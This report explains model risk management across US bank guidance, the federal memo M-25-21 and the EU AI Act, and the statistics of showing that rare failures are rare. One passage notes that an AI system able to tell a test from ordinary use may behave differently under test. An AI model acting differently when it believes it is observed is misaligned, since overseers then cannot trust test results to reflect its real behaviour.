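# Validating Risk Models and Setting Conservative Overrides for Systems Whose Failures Are Hard to Predict

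## What model risk is, and why some failure risks resist modelling

Banks, space agencies and nuclear regulators use quantitative models to estimate how likely a system is to fail and how severe the consequences would be. Model risk is the chance of harm from decisions based on such a model when the model is wrong or misused. Bank supervisors have written the most about it, and most of the vocabulary is theirs. But any oversight body (a regulator, supervisor, board or agency office) has the same problem when it must rely on an estimate it cannot check against many past failures.

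A bank supervisor may have to decide whether a bank can use its own model to set its capital requirement. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. If the supervisor accepts a model that underestimates losses, the bank holds too little capital, possibly for years before anyone notices, because the losses it underestimates are rare. If the supervisor rejects a good model, the bank ties up money it could have lent. The supervisor cannot safely wait to see whether the model is right, because the bank needs the capital before the losses occur.

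### Risk models and the systems they describe

A risk model is a quantitative method that estimates how likely or how costly a failure is. In 2011, the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which became the standard account of such methods. The guidance divides a model into three components: one takes in data and assumptions, one turns them into estimates, and one reports the estimates in a form that managers can use. It traces model risk to two causes. The model may contain an error, introduced anywhere from the design to the computer code, or a sound model may be misused, as when a lender fits a default model to salaried homeowners and then applies it to small businesses.

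Validation checks whether a risk model works for its intended use and where it stops working. The Federal Reserve and OCC name three core elements: reviewing the model's design and the evidence for it, monitoring the model once it is in use, and comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. The third includes backtesting, which compares past forecasts with later outcomes.

The two agencies made "effective challenge" their guiding principle because checks accomplish little if nobody acts on them. Effective challenge means critical review by people with the competence, incentive and influence to get a model changed. A skilled reviewer whose bonus depends on the model's approval has a reason to miss problems, and even one with no stake in the approval accomplishes little if management ignores the review. As evidence of influence, the agencies suggest a record of actual cases in which the bank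 changed a model, or its use of one, because of validation.

A conservative override is a rule or decision that adjusts, bounds or replaces a model's estimate in the direction of greater safety. The supervisor in the example could add a fifth to the bank's figure, set a floor under it, or reject the model and prescribe the calculation. A judgmental override is an expert's decision that can go in either direction, such as a loan officer's approval of an applicant with a failing score. The 2011 guidance accepts conservatism as a tool but says it is "not an excuse to avoid improving models".

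The word "model" becomes ambiguous when AI is involved. In banking, the model estimates the risk that loans carry. In AI, people also call the thing that carries the risk a model. If a bank lets a language model send payments, the AI system is the language model together with its tools and its access to accounts. The risk model is whatever method the bank uses to estimate how often a payment will go wrong, which could be a page of arithmetic. The risk model may be accurate even if the AI system is dangerous, or worthless even if the system is fairly safe.

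The OCC's framework for examiners on banks' use of AI contains an example of this ambiguity. The OCC (2026) observes that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. "Model" there means an AI system, and the comparison depends on what each system can do, not on whether anyone has estimated either risk well.

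### From an estimate to a capital requirement

Under bank capital rules, risk estimates help determine how much capital a bank must hold. Each asset is multiplied by a weight for its risk, and the results are added up to give the bank's risk-weighted assets. Most capital requirements are a percentage of that total, and 8% is the traditional international minimum. Under a standardised approach, the regulator sets the weights. With permission, a bank may use an internal model for some of them.

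The classic risk measure for a trading portfolio is value at risk (VaR), the loss that the portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. A ten-day 99% VaR of $4 million means that, by the model's estimate, the portfolio has a 1% chance of losing more than $4 million over the next ten trading days. A common way to calculate VaR is to take many past ten-day stretches of market prices, work out what today's portfolio would have gained or lost in each, rank the results, and find the loss that only the worst 1% exceed.

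The table combines the two for an invented bank. The trading line simplifies the market-risk rules that the Basel Committee, the international group of bank supervisors, adopted in 1996. Those rules required a bank to hold capital of at least three times its ten-day VaR. Multiplying that amount by 12.5 (1 divided by 8%) converts it into risk-weighted assets. Later rules are more elaborate.

| Holding | Amount | Calculation | Risk-weighted assets |
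|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | $200m | weight of 0% | $0 |
| Mortgages | $300m | weight of 50% | $150m |
| Business loans | $400m | weight of 100% | $400m |
| Trading portfolio | VaR of $4m | $4m × 3 × 12.5 | $150m |
| Total | | | $700m |

At 8%, the bank must hold $56 million of capital. Suppose that the price history behind the VaR figure came from a calm period, and that the correct figure was $8 million. The trading line should have been $300 million, the total $850 million and the requirement $68 million. By holding $56 million, the bank complies fully with the requirement as calculated but has $12 million less capital than it should.

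The multiplier of three is a conservative override, and it helps here because the $12 million that the bank holds against its trading portfolio still exceeds the corrected VaR of $8 million. But $12 million may not be enough, because VaR marks only where the worst 1% of outcomes begins. Losses beyond that point could be $9 million or $90 million, and the VaR would be the same.

This arithmetic is also why banks care so much about permission to use internal models. If the bank's own model cuts the weight on business loans from 100% to 60%, risk-weighted assets fall by $160 million and the capital requirement falls by $12.8 million, even though the loans haven't changed.

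### Four sources of difficulty

Short-term trading losses are about the easiest case for a risk model. A one-day 99% VaR yields some 250 forecasts a year, and losses should exceed it on two or three days. If they exceed it on fifteen, something is wrong with the model. The Federal Reserve and OCC also advised banks to check whether these days cluster and whether losses match the model at other percentiles. These checks need a steady supply of outcomes from a portfolio and a market that behave roughly the same from year to year. Many failures that worry oversight bodies provide neither a steady supply of outcomes nor that stability.

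Rare failures leave few records to test a model against. Suppose a model puts the chance that a dam collapses at 1 in 1,000 per year, and the true chance is 1 in 100. The dam would have a 98% chance of lasting twenty years if the model were right, and it still has an 82% chance at the true rate. Twenty years without a collapse therefore do very little to separate a good estimate from one that is wrong by a factor of ten. For models with long forecast horizons, the 2011 guidance recommends supplementing backtesting with "early warning" measures and extra tests over shorter periods. Where scarce data prevent validation before first use, the agencies wanted the bank to record the fact, tell senior management, and put other controls around the model. That is sensible, but it means safety has to depend on something other than the estimate.

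Past data describe a system as it was, and the system may have changed since. The two agencies give the example of a credit model that doesn't account for a change in a bank's standards for granting loans. New loans rarely default in their first months, so the model still looks accurate while the bank makes more and more loans whose risk it estimates badly. Good economic times make this worse, because loss estimates tend to become more optimistic when recent data include little stress. An AI system can change faster than a loan portfolio, since its developer may retrain it or connect it to new tools within months. The old version's clean record is then only weak evidence about the new one.

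Failure risks can be hard to model when several parts can fail from the same cause. For example, a hospital might have two backup generators that each fail to start 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail together 1 time in 10,000. But both generators are in the same basement, and in 1 of every 1,000 power cuts, the storm that caused the cut also floods the basement and disables both. This raises the chance of losing both to about 11 in 10,000, with nearly all of the risk coming from the flood. Testing the generators one at a time would not reveal this.

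Risk models that share data, assumptions or methods can fail together in the same way, which is why the Federal Reserve and OCC asked banks to judge model risk in the aggregate. *How SR 26-2 Changes the Model Risk Playbook*, from the bankers' association ProSight, notes that in current practice a fault in one widely used input could affect models across a bank's inventory. Agreement between two models therefore gives little reassurance if both were fitted to the same ten years of prices.

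Some failure risks resist modelling because people or systems react to being measured. For example, an employer might limit the ten-day 99% VaR of each of a trader's positions. The trader sells protection against a market crash, collecting $200,000 every ten days, with a 0.5% chance each time of losing $50 million. Because the chance of that loss is below 1%, 99% VaR doesn't capture it, so the position adds nothing to the trader's VaR even though it loses money on average. The limit has steered the trader towards the risk that VaR leaves out. This can happen without any intent, simply because the trader looks for trades within the limit that look profitable.

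The 2011 guidance describes a milder form of this problem among model users, who tend to dispute results that hurt them and let errors in their favour pass. Their complaints are therefore a biased sample of a model's faults. The problem is worse with an AI system that can tell a test from ordinary use, because its behaviour under test is not a fair sample of its behaviour elsewhere. More tests of the same kind would only make a misleading estimate look more precise.

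### US guidance from 2011 to 2026

The OCC issued advice on validating models in 2000. The 2011 guidance went further and covered a model's whole life, from development to board oversight. Bankers still call it SR 11-7, the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter to its examiners, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted the text in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with new joint guidance, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) attributes the change to fifteen years of supervisory experience and industry feedback, and to a wish to fit the guidance to each bank's size and risks. The agencies issued both versions without first seeking public comment, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out in *Federal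 Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other agencies, defines a model more narrowly than the 2011 definition did. The earlier definition covered practically any quantitative method that turned data into estimates, even one whose inputs were entirely expert judgment, as long as the output was a number. Now a model must be "complex" and must apply statistical, economic or financial theory. This excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software with no such theory behind it. The new guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI for now.

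The 2026 guidance also drops the sentence about expert judgment. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), from the law firm Orrick, lists approaches with qualitative inputs among the tools that banks may now be able to remove from their inventories. This is a problem for rare failures, because experts are often the only source for their probabilities. A spreadsheet that multiplies three expert guesses may well fall outside the 2026 definition, even though this sort of estimate most needs outside criticism. The new guidance does still discuss models whose design relies on expert judgment, so the exclusion is not total.

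The agencies also changed the definition of model risk from the potential for "adverse consequences" in 2011, which included poor strategic decisions and damage to reputation, to "adverse financial consequences". CRA, a consultancy that sells model-risk services, objects in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) that failures in fair lending or money-laundering controls often start as legal trouble and become financial later. The older wording is better suited to an oversight body concerned with harm to the public.

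The 2011 and 2026 guidance differ on annual review, but the difference is easy to overstate. The 2011 text called for a review of every model at least once a year, but that review could just confirm earlier validation work. Full revalidation was to follow at "some fixed interval", which the agencies did not specify. In 2025 the OCC had to remind community banks that its guidance did not require annual validation, as it notes in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the new guidance. The new guidance sets no interval. The agencies still expect banks generally to validate a model before first use, but their example of an exception has changed from a lack of the data needed for validation to "an urgent business need", with limits on use or closer monitoring in the meantime.

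The current guidance mostly keeps the principle of independence but gives less detail about how to achieve it. The earlier text asked that validators generally have no responsibility for the model and no stake in its approval, and it discussed pay, reporting lines and the authority to challenge developers. The agencies have removed this list of arrangements, which an examiner could look for. They now hold that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on organisational structure, though they still want reviewers to be independent enough to stay objective. They had conceded much of this in 2011, when they wrote that independence "should be judged by actions and outcomes".

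The texts differ most in enforceability. Sullivan & Cromwell note that the 2011 guidance was also formally non-binding, but that the agencies did not say so in the text and tied several passages to "supervisory expectations", which left banks unsure of the consequences of departing from it. In the 2026 version, the agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote preserves their power to act on violations of law, and on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds a weak validation must therefore argue that it is unsafe, whereas citing the guidance might once have been enough. That argument is hard to win before a rare failure occurs, because the failure itself would be the best evidence.

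Supporters of the revision say the old text had become a burden. Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, told the ABA Banking Journal (*Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance*, 2026) that it predated generative AI, caused "a great deal of regulatory uncertainty" and held back innovation. Orrick also reports complaints that examiners and banks had applied the guidance more rigidly than its drafters intended, especially at community banks. CRA found that many practitioners were glad to concentrate on the models that matter most, but some worried about the lack of guidance on newer AI and about what banks must now know about the models they buy from vendors.

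Critics mainly worry that compliance staff will find it harder to insist on prudent controls. Matt Kelly and Tom Fox argue on the Compliance Podcast Network (*Banking Regulators Cut Model Risk Guidance*) that the agencies replaced clear expectations with thin principles, so an internal auditor or compliance officer can no longer point to a text that calls for such a control. They also say enforcement may become more arbitrary as the agencies lose staff. They contrast 109 old pages with 12 new ones. The 2011 guidance ran to only 21 pages, and the larger figure is probably that of an OCC handbook booklet withdrawn at the same time, but their point about lost detail still holds. Orrick, which is friendlier to the change, notes that the new guidance omits passages on backtesting VaR, early-warning measures and analysing overrides. In a wider dispute about bank supervision, the Senate Banking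 Committee's top Democrat has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

It is too early to tell from bank losses who is right. But the supporters' best evidence concerns small banks, and the agencies had already addressed it with the OCC's 2025 clarification and a new threshold that makes the guidance mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The promise of no supervisory criticism also covers the largest banks, whose model errors would cost the most, and complaints about heavy-handed treatment of community banks do little to justify it.

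## Deciding which models and AI uses need scrutiny

The $30 billion threshold sorts banks by size, but a large bank may run hundreds of models and can't review them all with the same care. So its first task is to list what it uses, rate each item, and match the depth of review to the rating. The list matters most, because a model left off it won't be reviewed. Any oversight body has the same first task.

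The rating for a model or AI use should depend mainly on what happens if it fails. If dam models that estimated a low chance of collapse got only a light review, reviewers would be least likely to catch the models that most underestimated the danger.

### Materiality and inherent risk in banks

The 2026 US bank guidance separates a model's materiality from its inherent risk. Materiality is how much depends on the model, and it combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is the weight that the model's output carries in business decisions, which a bank can measure by, for example, the size of the portfolio. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and the agencies generally see more risk in models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks. Inherent risk is how easily the model could be wrong, and it rises with complexity, critical assumptions, poor inputs and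 gaps in the data.

A model's inherent risk and its materiality often differ. A scorecard with ten inputs and twenty years of data has low inherent risk, but if a bank uses it to decide on $2 billion of mortgages, even a small error is expensive. A neural network that predicts how many customers will visit a branch may be badly wrong without losing the bank much money. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies give no formula for combining the two ratings, but they want more rigorous oversight of more material models. For an immaterial model, a bank may only need to identify it, monitor its performance, and watch for conditions that would make it material. It seems better to let materiality set the depth of the review and use inherent risk to decide where the reviewer looks first, because averaging the ratings could give the scorecard and the neural network the same score.

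Portfolio size is a poor measure of exposure when losses can exceed the amount nominally at risk. For example, a trader who sells crash protection looks unimportant when judged by revenue.

The 2011 guidance said banks should keep an inventory of models. The 2026 text calls this "common industry practice" and adds that an effective inventory holds enough information to understand the risks of models individually and together. Suppose a bank gives a full review to any model covering more than $100 million of loans. It has six models that cover $50 million each, and all six take property values from the same index. If the index is 15% too high, the bank misjudges $300 million of lending at once, though none of the six models qualified for a full review. An inventory with a column for data sources would show that the six models share an index.

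### Generative and agentic AI in banks

A footnote in the 2026 guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions such as sending payments. The agencies explain that both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI, such as machine-learning models that predict defaults.

Excluding language models from the guidance makes some sense. Much of validation consists of comparing numerical estimates with outcomes, and a drafted email has no outcome to compare. A vendor may also update a language model before a bank has finished validating the previous version. But the exclusion is based on the technology rather than its use. If a bank uses a language model to estimate an applicant's probability of default, the guidance doesn't cover it, even though it would cover a conventional model that produced an estimate for the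 same lending decision.

Banks still have to control the excluded systems. Under the footnote, a bank's own risk-management and governance practices should determine the controls for any tool outside the guidance, so each bank chooses its own method. In April 2026 the three agencies announced that they would issue a request for information about how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI. The request creates no rules and only collects views before the agencies decide whether to act (The Daily Record, 2026). The agencies do not appear to have issued the request by early December.

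Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three top US regulators were questioning banks about advanced AI. Their questions included whether banks use Chinese-developed technology and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems.

The OCC's November framework for examiners fills part of the gap. Following a recent executive order, it uses the term "super intelligence" for everything that the law previously called AI, including ordinary chatbots. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists factors that a bank might consider when rating a use, including the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, how independently the system acts, and what it has permission to do. Reversibility and permissions are useful additions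 to exposure and purpose, because a bank may never recover a mistaken payment, whereas it can correct an error in a draft.

The framework sets no expectations for banks, so ignoring it breaks no rule. The OCC also says banks are not required to add up AI risk across the whole bank. That is hard to defend, because the 2026 guidance tells banks to look for shared data and methods among conventional models, and twenty AI tools built on one vendor's language model have more in common than six loan models that use the same property index.

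### High-impact AI in US agencies

The US government rates its own AI by the part that an output plays in a decision. The Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) sets out the policy. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued it on 3 April as memo M-25-21. AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to credit or public services, health, safety, or critical infrastructure. A use that meets this definition is high-impact even if a human approves the decision. A system can count as AI however simple it is, unless it only follows rules written by people.

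The memo adds fifteen categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include making medical diagnoses, identifying criminal suspects, deciding on loans and benefits, and detecting fraud against government services. An official who believes a listed use doesn't meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary.

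Agencies must put seven minimum practices in place for each high-impact use:

- testing before deployment
- an impact assessment, with comments from an internal reviewer who did not help develop the AI and a signature from the person accepting the risk
- monitoring for poor performance and harm
- training for operators
- human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
- human review and a chance to appeal for the people affected, when appropriate
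- a way for users and the public to give feedback, where appropriate

Agencies had 365 days to do this. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" it. This requirement is much stronger than anything in the bank guidance, because an unfinished review counts against continued use.

The practices have two exceptions. A chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. Pilots are also exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them, though agencies must still apply the practices where practicable. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, notes that M-25-21 added the pilot exemption,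 which was not in the 2024 memo it replaced. She expects agencies to use their discretion unevenly, since some chief AI officers have dedicated staff and others combine the job with unrelated duties.

### The April 2026 deadline

Several agencies were not ready when the deadline passed on 3 April 2026. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and examined their public inventories for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and had retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any use that did not comply.

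The duty to stop had less effect at other agencies. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use had not yet met all the requirements. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete and the monitoring protocols as in progress. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, neither replied nor posted updated inventories. Homeland Security's uses include an app that lets agents identify people from photographs. The department had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution rejected this excuse because "people knew this deadline was coming up".

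Some agencies changed the rating instead. The Environmental Protection Agency moved an AI records-management system from high-impact to not high-impact. The Department of Energy did the same with its two deployed high-impact uses, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, so the minimum practices no longer applied to them. These changes may well be correct, because an office assistant's output is rarely a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. But outsiders need the reasons to tell whether an agency corrected a mistake or evaded the requirements, and the duty to publish those reasons is clearest for the fifteen listed categories. An agency may be able to downgrade other uses without explanation.

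One oddity in the inventories is that the Department of Energy waived independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos that it rates as not high-impact, so the requirement shouldn't have applied. The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses. That may be accurate, but a count of zero doesn't show how thoroughly an agency searched. Langevin cites a 2023 study that found nearly half of federal agencies had not published required inventories despite demonstrably using machine learning.

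### High-risk AI in the EU

The EU's AI Act covers companies as well as public authorities, and it relies mainly on lists. Its Annex III names eight areas in which AI systems can be high-risk:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, including credit and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

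An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that other EU law already subjects to outside safety assessment, as it does lifts and many medical devices. The provider, usually the developer, must then document the system, manage its risks, design it for human oversight and assess its conformity with the Act before selling it. An Annex III system can be exempt from these duties if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does only a narrow preparatory task, but systems that profile people are never exempt. Providers of general-purpose AI models have separate duties.

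A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, partly because technical standards were delayed. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, previously August 2026, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An Annex III system already on the market by its date has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank could therefore buy a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and run it for years outside the high-risk rules, as long as nobody substantially modified it.

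A list of high-risk uses leaves less room for argument than a general definition. Under the AI Act, a credit-scoring system for individuals is high-risk however little the lender claims to rely on it. But lists miss uses that nobody foresaw, which often have no failure record. M-25-21 has the better design in principle because it combines a general definition that covers new uses with a list that limits arguments about familiar ones. Its weakness is that an agency rates the systems it wants to use. Under the AI Act, the provider makes the first judgment and may know little about how its customers will use the system.

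### Three uses compared

The table rates three hypothetical tools as if a US bank, a US federal agency and an EU organisation each used them. The credit-scoring model is a statistical formula that decides on $400 million of consumer loans. The benefit-fraud flag uses machine learning to hold suspicious payments until a caseworker checks them. The meeting summariser is a language model that writes up staff meetings.

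| Use | 2026 bank guidance | M-25-21 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-scoring model | High materiality, modest inherent risk | Presumed high-impact for federal loans | High-risk |
| Benefit-fraud flag | Probably low materiality, higher inherent risk | Presumed high-impact | High-risk if it helps decide whether to cut or stop benefits |
| Meeting summariser | Outside the guidance | Not high-impact | Not high-risk |

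The credit-scoring model needs scrutiny under all three schemes, even though it may be the best understood of the three systems. Bank examiners now have less guidance on such models, because the OCC (2026) rescinded its 1997 examination guidance on them when it issued the new text.

The two approaches treat the fraud flag differently. Suppose it screens 100,000 payments a month, averaging $600, of which 1% are fraudulent. It catches 80% of the fraudulent payments and wrongly holds 2% of the honest ones. It therefore holds 800 fraudulent payments and 1,980 honest ones, so 71% of the held payments belong to honest claimants. For a bank that handles the payments under contract, holding $1.7 million for a few days is minor compared with a $400 million loan book. But some of the 1,980 honest claimants may miss their rent. Measuring exposure by the bank's money leaves out this harm, while M-25-21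 starts from the effect on the claimants.

The summariser's low rating applies only while its use stays the same. If a tribunal starts using it to write up benefit appeals, and the judge decides from the summary, its output could become a principal basis for the decision. In the EU, the provider might still claim the exemption for preparatory work. An inventory should list uses as well as products, because the same software could write up both staff meetings and appeals.

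### Relabelling and splitting

An organisation can avoid review by changing how it describes a use, most easily by calling an output advisory so that it no longer looks like a principal basis for the decision. How staff use the output is better evidence of its role. If caseworkers release only 1 in 200 of the payments that the fraud flag holds, either the flag is very accurate or they are deferring to it. The agency can find out which by hiding the flag in a random sample of flagged cases. If caseworkers then pay most of those claims, the flag is determining the outcome.

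Replacing the machine-learning flag with handwritten rules would be an even more effective way to evade scrutiny. A rule that holds payments to anyone who has changed address three times in a year could stop as many honest payments as the original flag. But it would probably fall outside all three schemes, because each excludes simple rule-following software in some form. The OCC's framework handles this better because it rates the consequences of an action rather than the sophistication of the software.

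The EU amendment partly guards against relabelling. Orrick explains that it narrows the term "safety component" to exclude AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or performance, but a system still qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety. A lift controller that its manufacturer describes as a ride-comfort feature would therefore still be a safety component if a fault could injure passengers.

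Splitting a system into parts can keep each part below the threshold for scrutiny. The bank with the $400 million loan book could replace its model with eight regional ones covering $50 million each, all below its $100 million line for full review. An agency could use one tool to extract facts from a claim, another to score it and a third to draft the refusal, and each tool's owner could truthfully deny that their tool was the principal basis for the decision. Systems can also be split by accident when separate teams buy separate tools. A reviewer can find such chains by taking fifty refused claims, listing every system that handled each one, and rating the systems together. Adding up exposure by owner, vendor and data source will reveal the eight regional models.

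A series of short pilots or small upgrades can also split a use over time, so that no single step counts as a substantial modification. Reviewers should compare the current system with the version they last reviewed, since comparing it with last month's version would miss the accumulated change.

Broad labels can hide risk even when nobody is trying to evade scrutiny. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) gives the example of credit ratings in the early 2000s, when investors and regulators treated everything rated AAA as low-risk, whether it was ordinary corporate debt or the top slice of a pool of repackaged mortgage securities. An inventory has the same problem if it has a single entry for an AI office assistant that 5,000 people use in different ways.

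Comparing successive inventories, as FedScoop did, shows which uses received a lower rating even though they hadn't changed. Any such downgrade should require a written reason and approval from someone outside the team that runs the system. An oversight body can find uses missing from the inventory by checking it against purchasing records, software access logs and public complaints. Complaints are especially useful because the people who make them have no stake in keeping the rating low.

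## Working out how much the evidence can show

Before examining a risk model, an oversight body can quickly calculate the lowest failure rate that the system's record could support. It counts the trials or years on record and assumes that no failures occurred in any of them. If the developer claims a much lower rate, the claim must rest on something other than the record, and the reviewers need to find out what.

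### The rule of three

Suppose a vendor sells a bank an AI agent that sends payments, and claims that it gets only 1 payment in 100,000 wrong. The bank runs 10,000 test payments and finds no errors. If every payment has the same chance p of an error, and errors occur independently, the chance of no errors in n payments is (1 − p)^n.

By convention, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

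(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The bank's 10,000 clean payments therefore put the error rate below about 3 in 10,000. If the bank sends 2 million payments a year, there could be up to about 600 errors, compared with 20 under the vendor's claim. To support the vendor's number from testing alone, the bank would need about 300,000 clean payments. The agent may well be as good as the vendor says, but the bank can't tell from this test.

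| Claimed failure rate | Clean trials needed | How long that could take |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 per rocket launch | 300 launches | 30 years at 10 launches a year |
| 1 in 1,000 per year for a dam | 3,000 dam-years | 30 years with 100 similar dams |
| 1 in 100,000 per payment | 300,000 payments | 8 weeks at 2 million payments a year |
| 1 in a billion per flight hour | 3 billion hours | 1,000 years with 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year |

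Daily VaR forecasts accumulate fast enough for this kind of check, but a bank's operational-risk model that estimates a once-in-1,000-years loss has the same problem as the dam. Failures make the requirement stricter. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 after one failure and 6.3 after two. With no failures, it becomes 4.6 for 99% confidence.

The number of trials is often smaller than it looks. If the bank made its 10,000 test payments by taking 100 invoices and changing the names and amounts on each, and the agent's errors depend mostly on the layout of the invoice, the bank has closer to 100 trials. The upper bound is then 3%. The bank also has to restart the count when the vendor updates the agent, unless someone can show that the update couldn't have made the agent worse.

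### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

Safety-critical software often has to meet targets like the one in the table's last row. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this rate still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft has many critical systems, so the target is reasonable, but it is difficult to show that a system meets it.

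Their argument uses Bayesian statistics, which combine what an observer believed before a test with what the test found. Suppose the observer has no prior view of the failure rate, and the software has run for T hours without failing. The chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is then

T / (T + t)

By this estimate, a system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of running for another thousand. An even chance of lasting a billion more hours would require a billion hours without failure. This method and the rule of three come from different schools of statistics, but their results generally agree to within a factor of ten.

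An observer with strong prior beliefs can reach a stronger conclusion, but that conclusion rests mostly on those beliefs. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the observer wants even odds that the software will run for a million hours without failing, but is willing to test it for only a thousand. The observer essentially has to believe the million-hour figure before the test begins.

Developers fix the faults they find, and statisticians have built models of how software reliability grows as they do so. These models work fairly well for modest reliability targets, but further testing brings diminishing returns. In test data from a command and control system, raising the average time between failures by a factor of 3.6 took almost twelve times as much total testing. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, while those that rarely cause failures stay hidden. In some large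 systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Any fix can also introduce a new fault, so a cautious reviewer would want a long run without failures after the last fix.

A developer's good history helps less than one might expect. If a company has used the same method for ten products and all ten met their targets, an observer with no prior view of the method should still put the chance that the eleventh misses its targets at 1 in 12, even if it really is similar to the others. Computer proof-checking has made errors in mathematical proofs much rarer since 1993, but a proof still applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, and that description may leave out whatever causes the accident.

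Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They found that standard statistical methods would need impractical amounts of testing, and that reliability growth models don't solve this problem. They also considered fault-tolerant software, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the system compares their answers. If three versions each fail on 1 input in 10,000, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on only about 3 inputs in 100 million. But they argue that nobody can justify assuming independence. Some inputs are hard for every team, so the versions tend to fail on the same ones, much as one flood disabled both of the hospital's generators.

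There is some disagreement about how far this pessimism should go. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that only following a standard in such cases may miss chances to reduce risk. Ashmore accepts that quantification is unlikely to be practical for all software. This is consistent with the 1993 papers, which object to extreme claims but allow modest ones. Those papers do not justify refusing to quantify anything just because nobody can prove a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

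Some systems are extremely reliable. The Bell telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers learned this from years of use across many copies, and a regulator usually has to decide earlier. *Design for validation* reports that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320 even though the authority's head of avionics, Brian Perry, conceded that it could not fully verify the aircraft's software. The paper recommends designing systems so that their reliability doesn't depend directly on quantities that nobody can measure accurately. A regulator can ask for this at the design stage, when the system is still cheap to change.

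### What 271 million driverless miles can show

Self-driving cars are a good test of the rule of three because at least one company's mileage is public. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) puts the national rate for 2025 at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 273 million miles. So even if nobody had died in a crash involving a Waymo, the company would only now have driven nearly enough miles to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no worse than the national average. The requirement rises as roads get safer. *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026), from the federal road-safety agency NHTSA, estimates 0.99 deaths per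 100 million miles for the first quarter of 2026, which would require 303 million miles.

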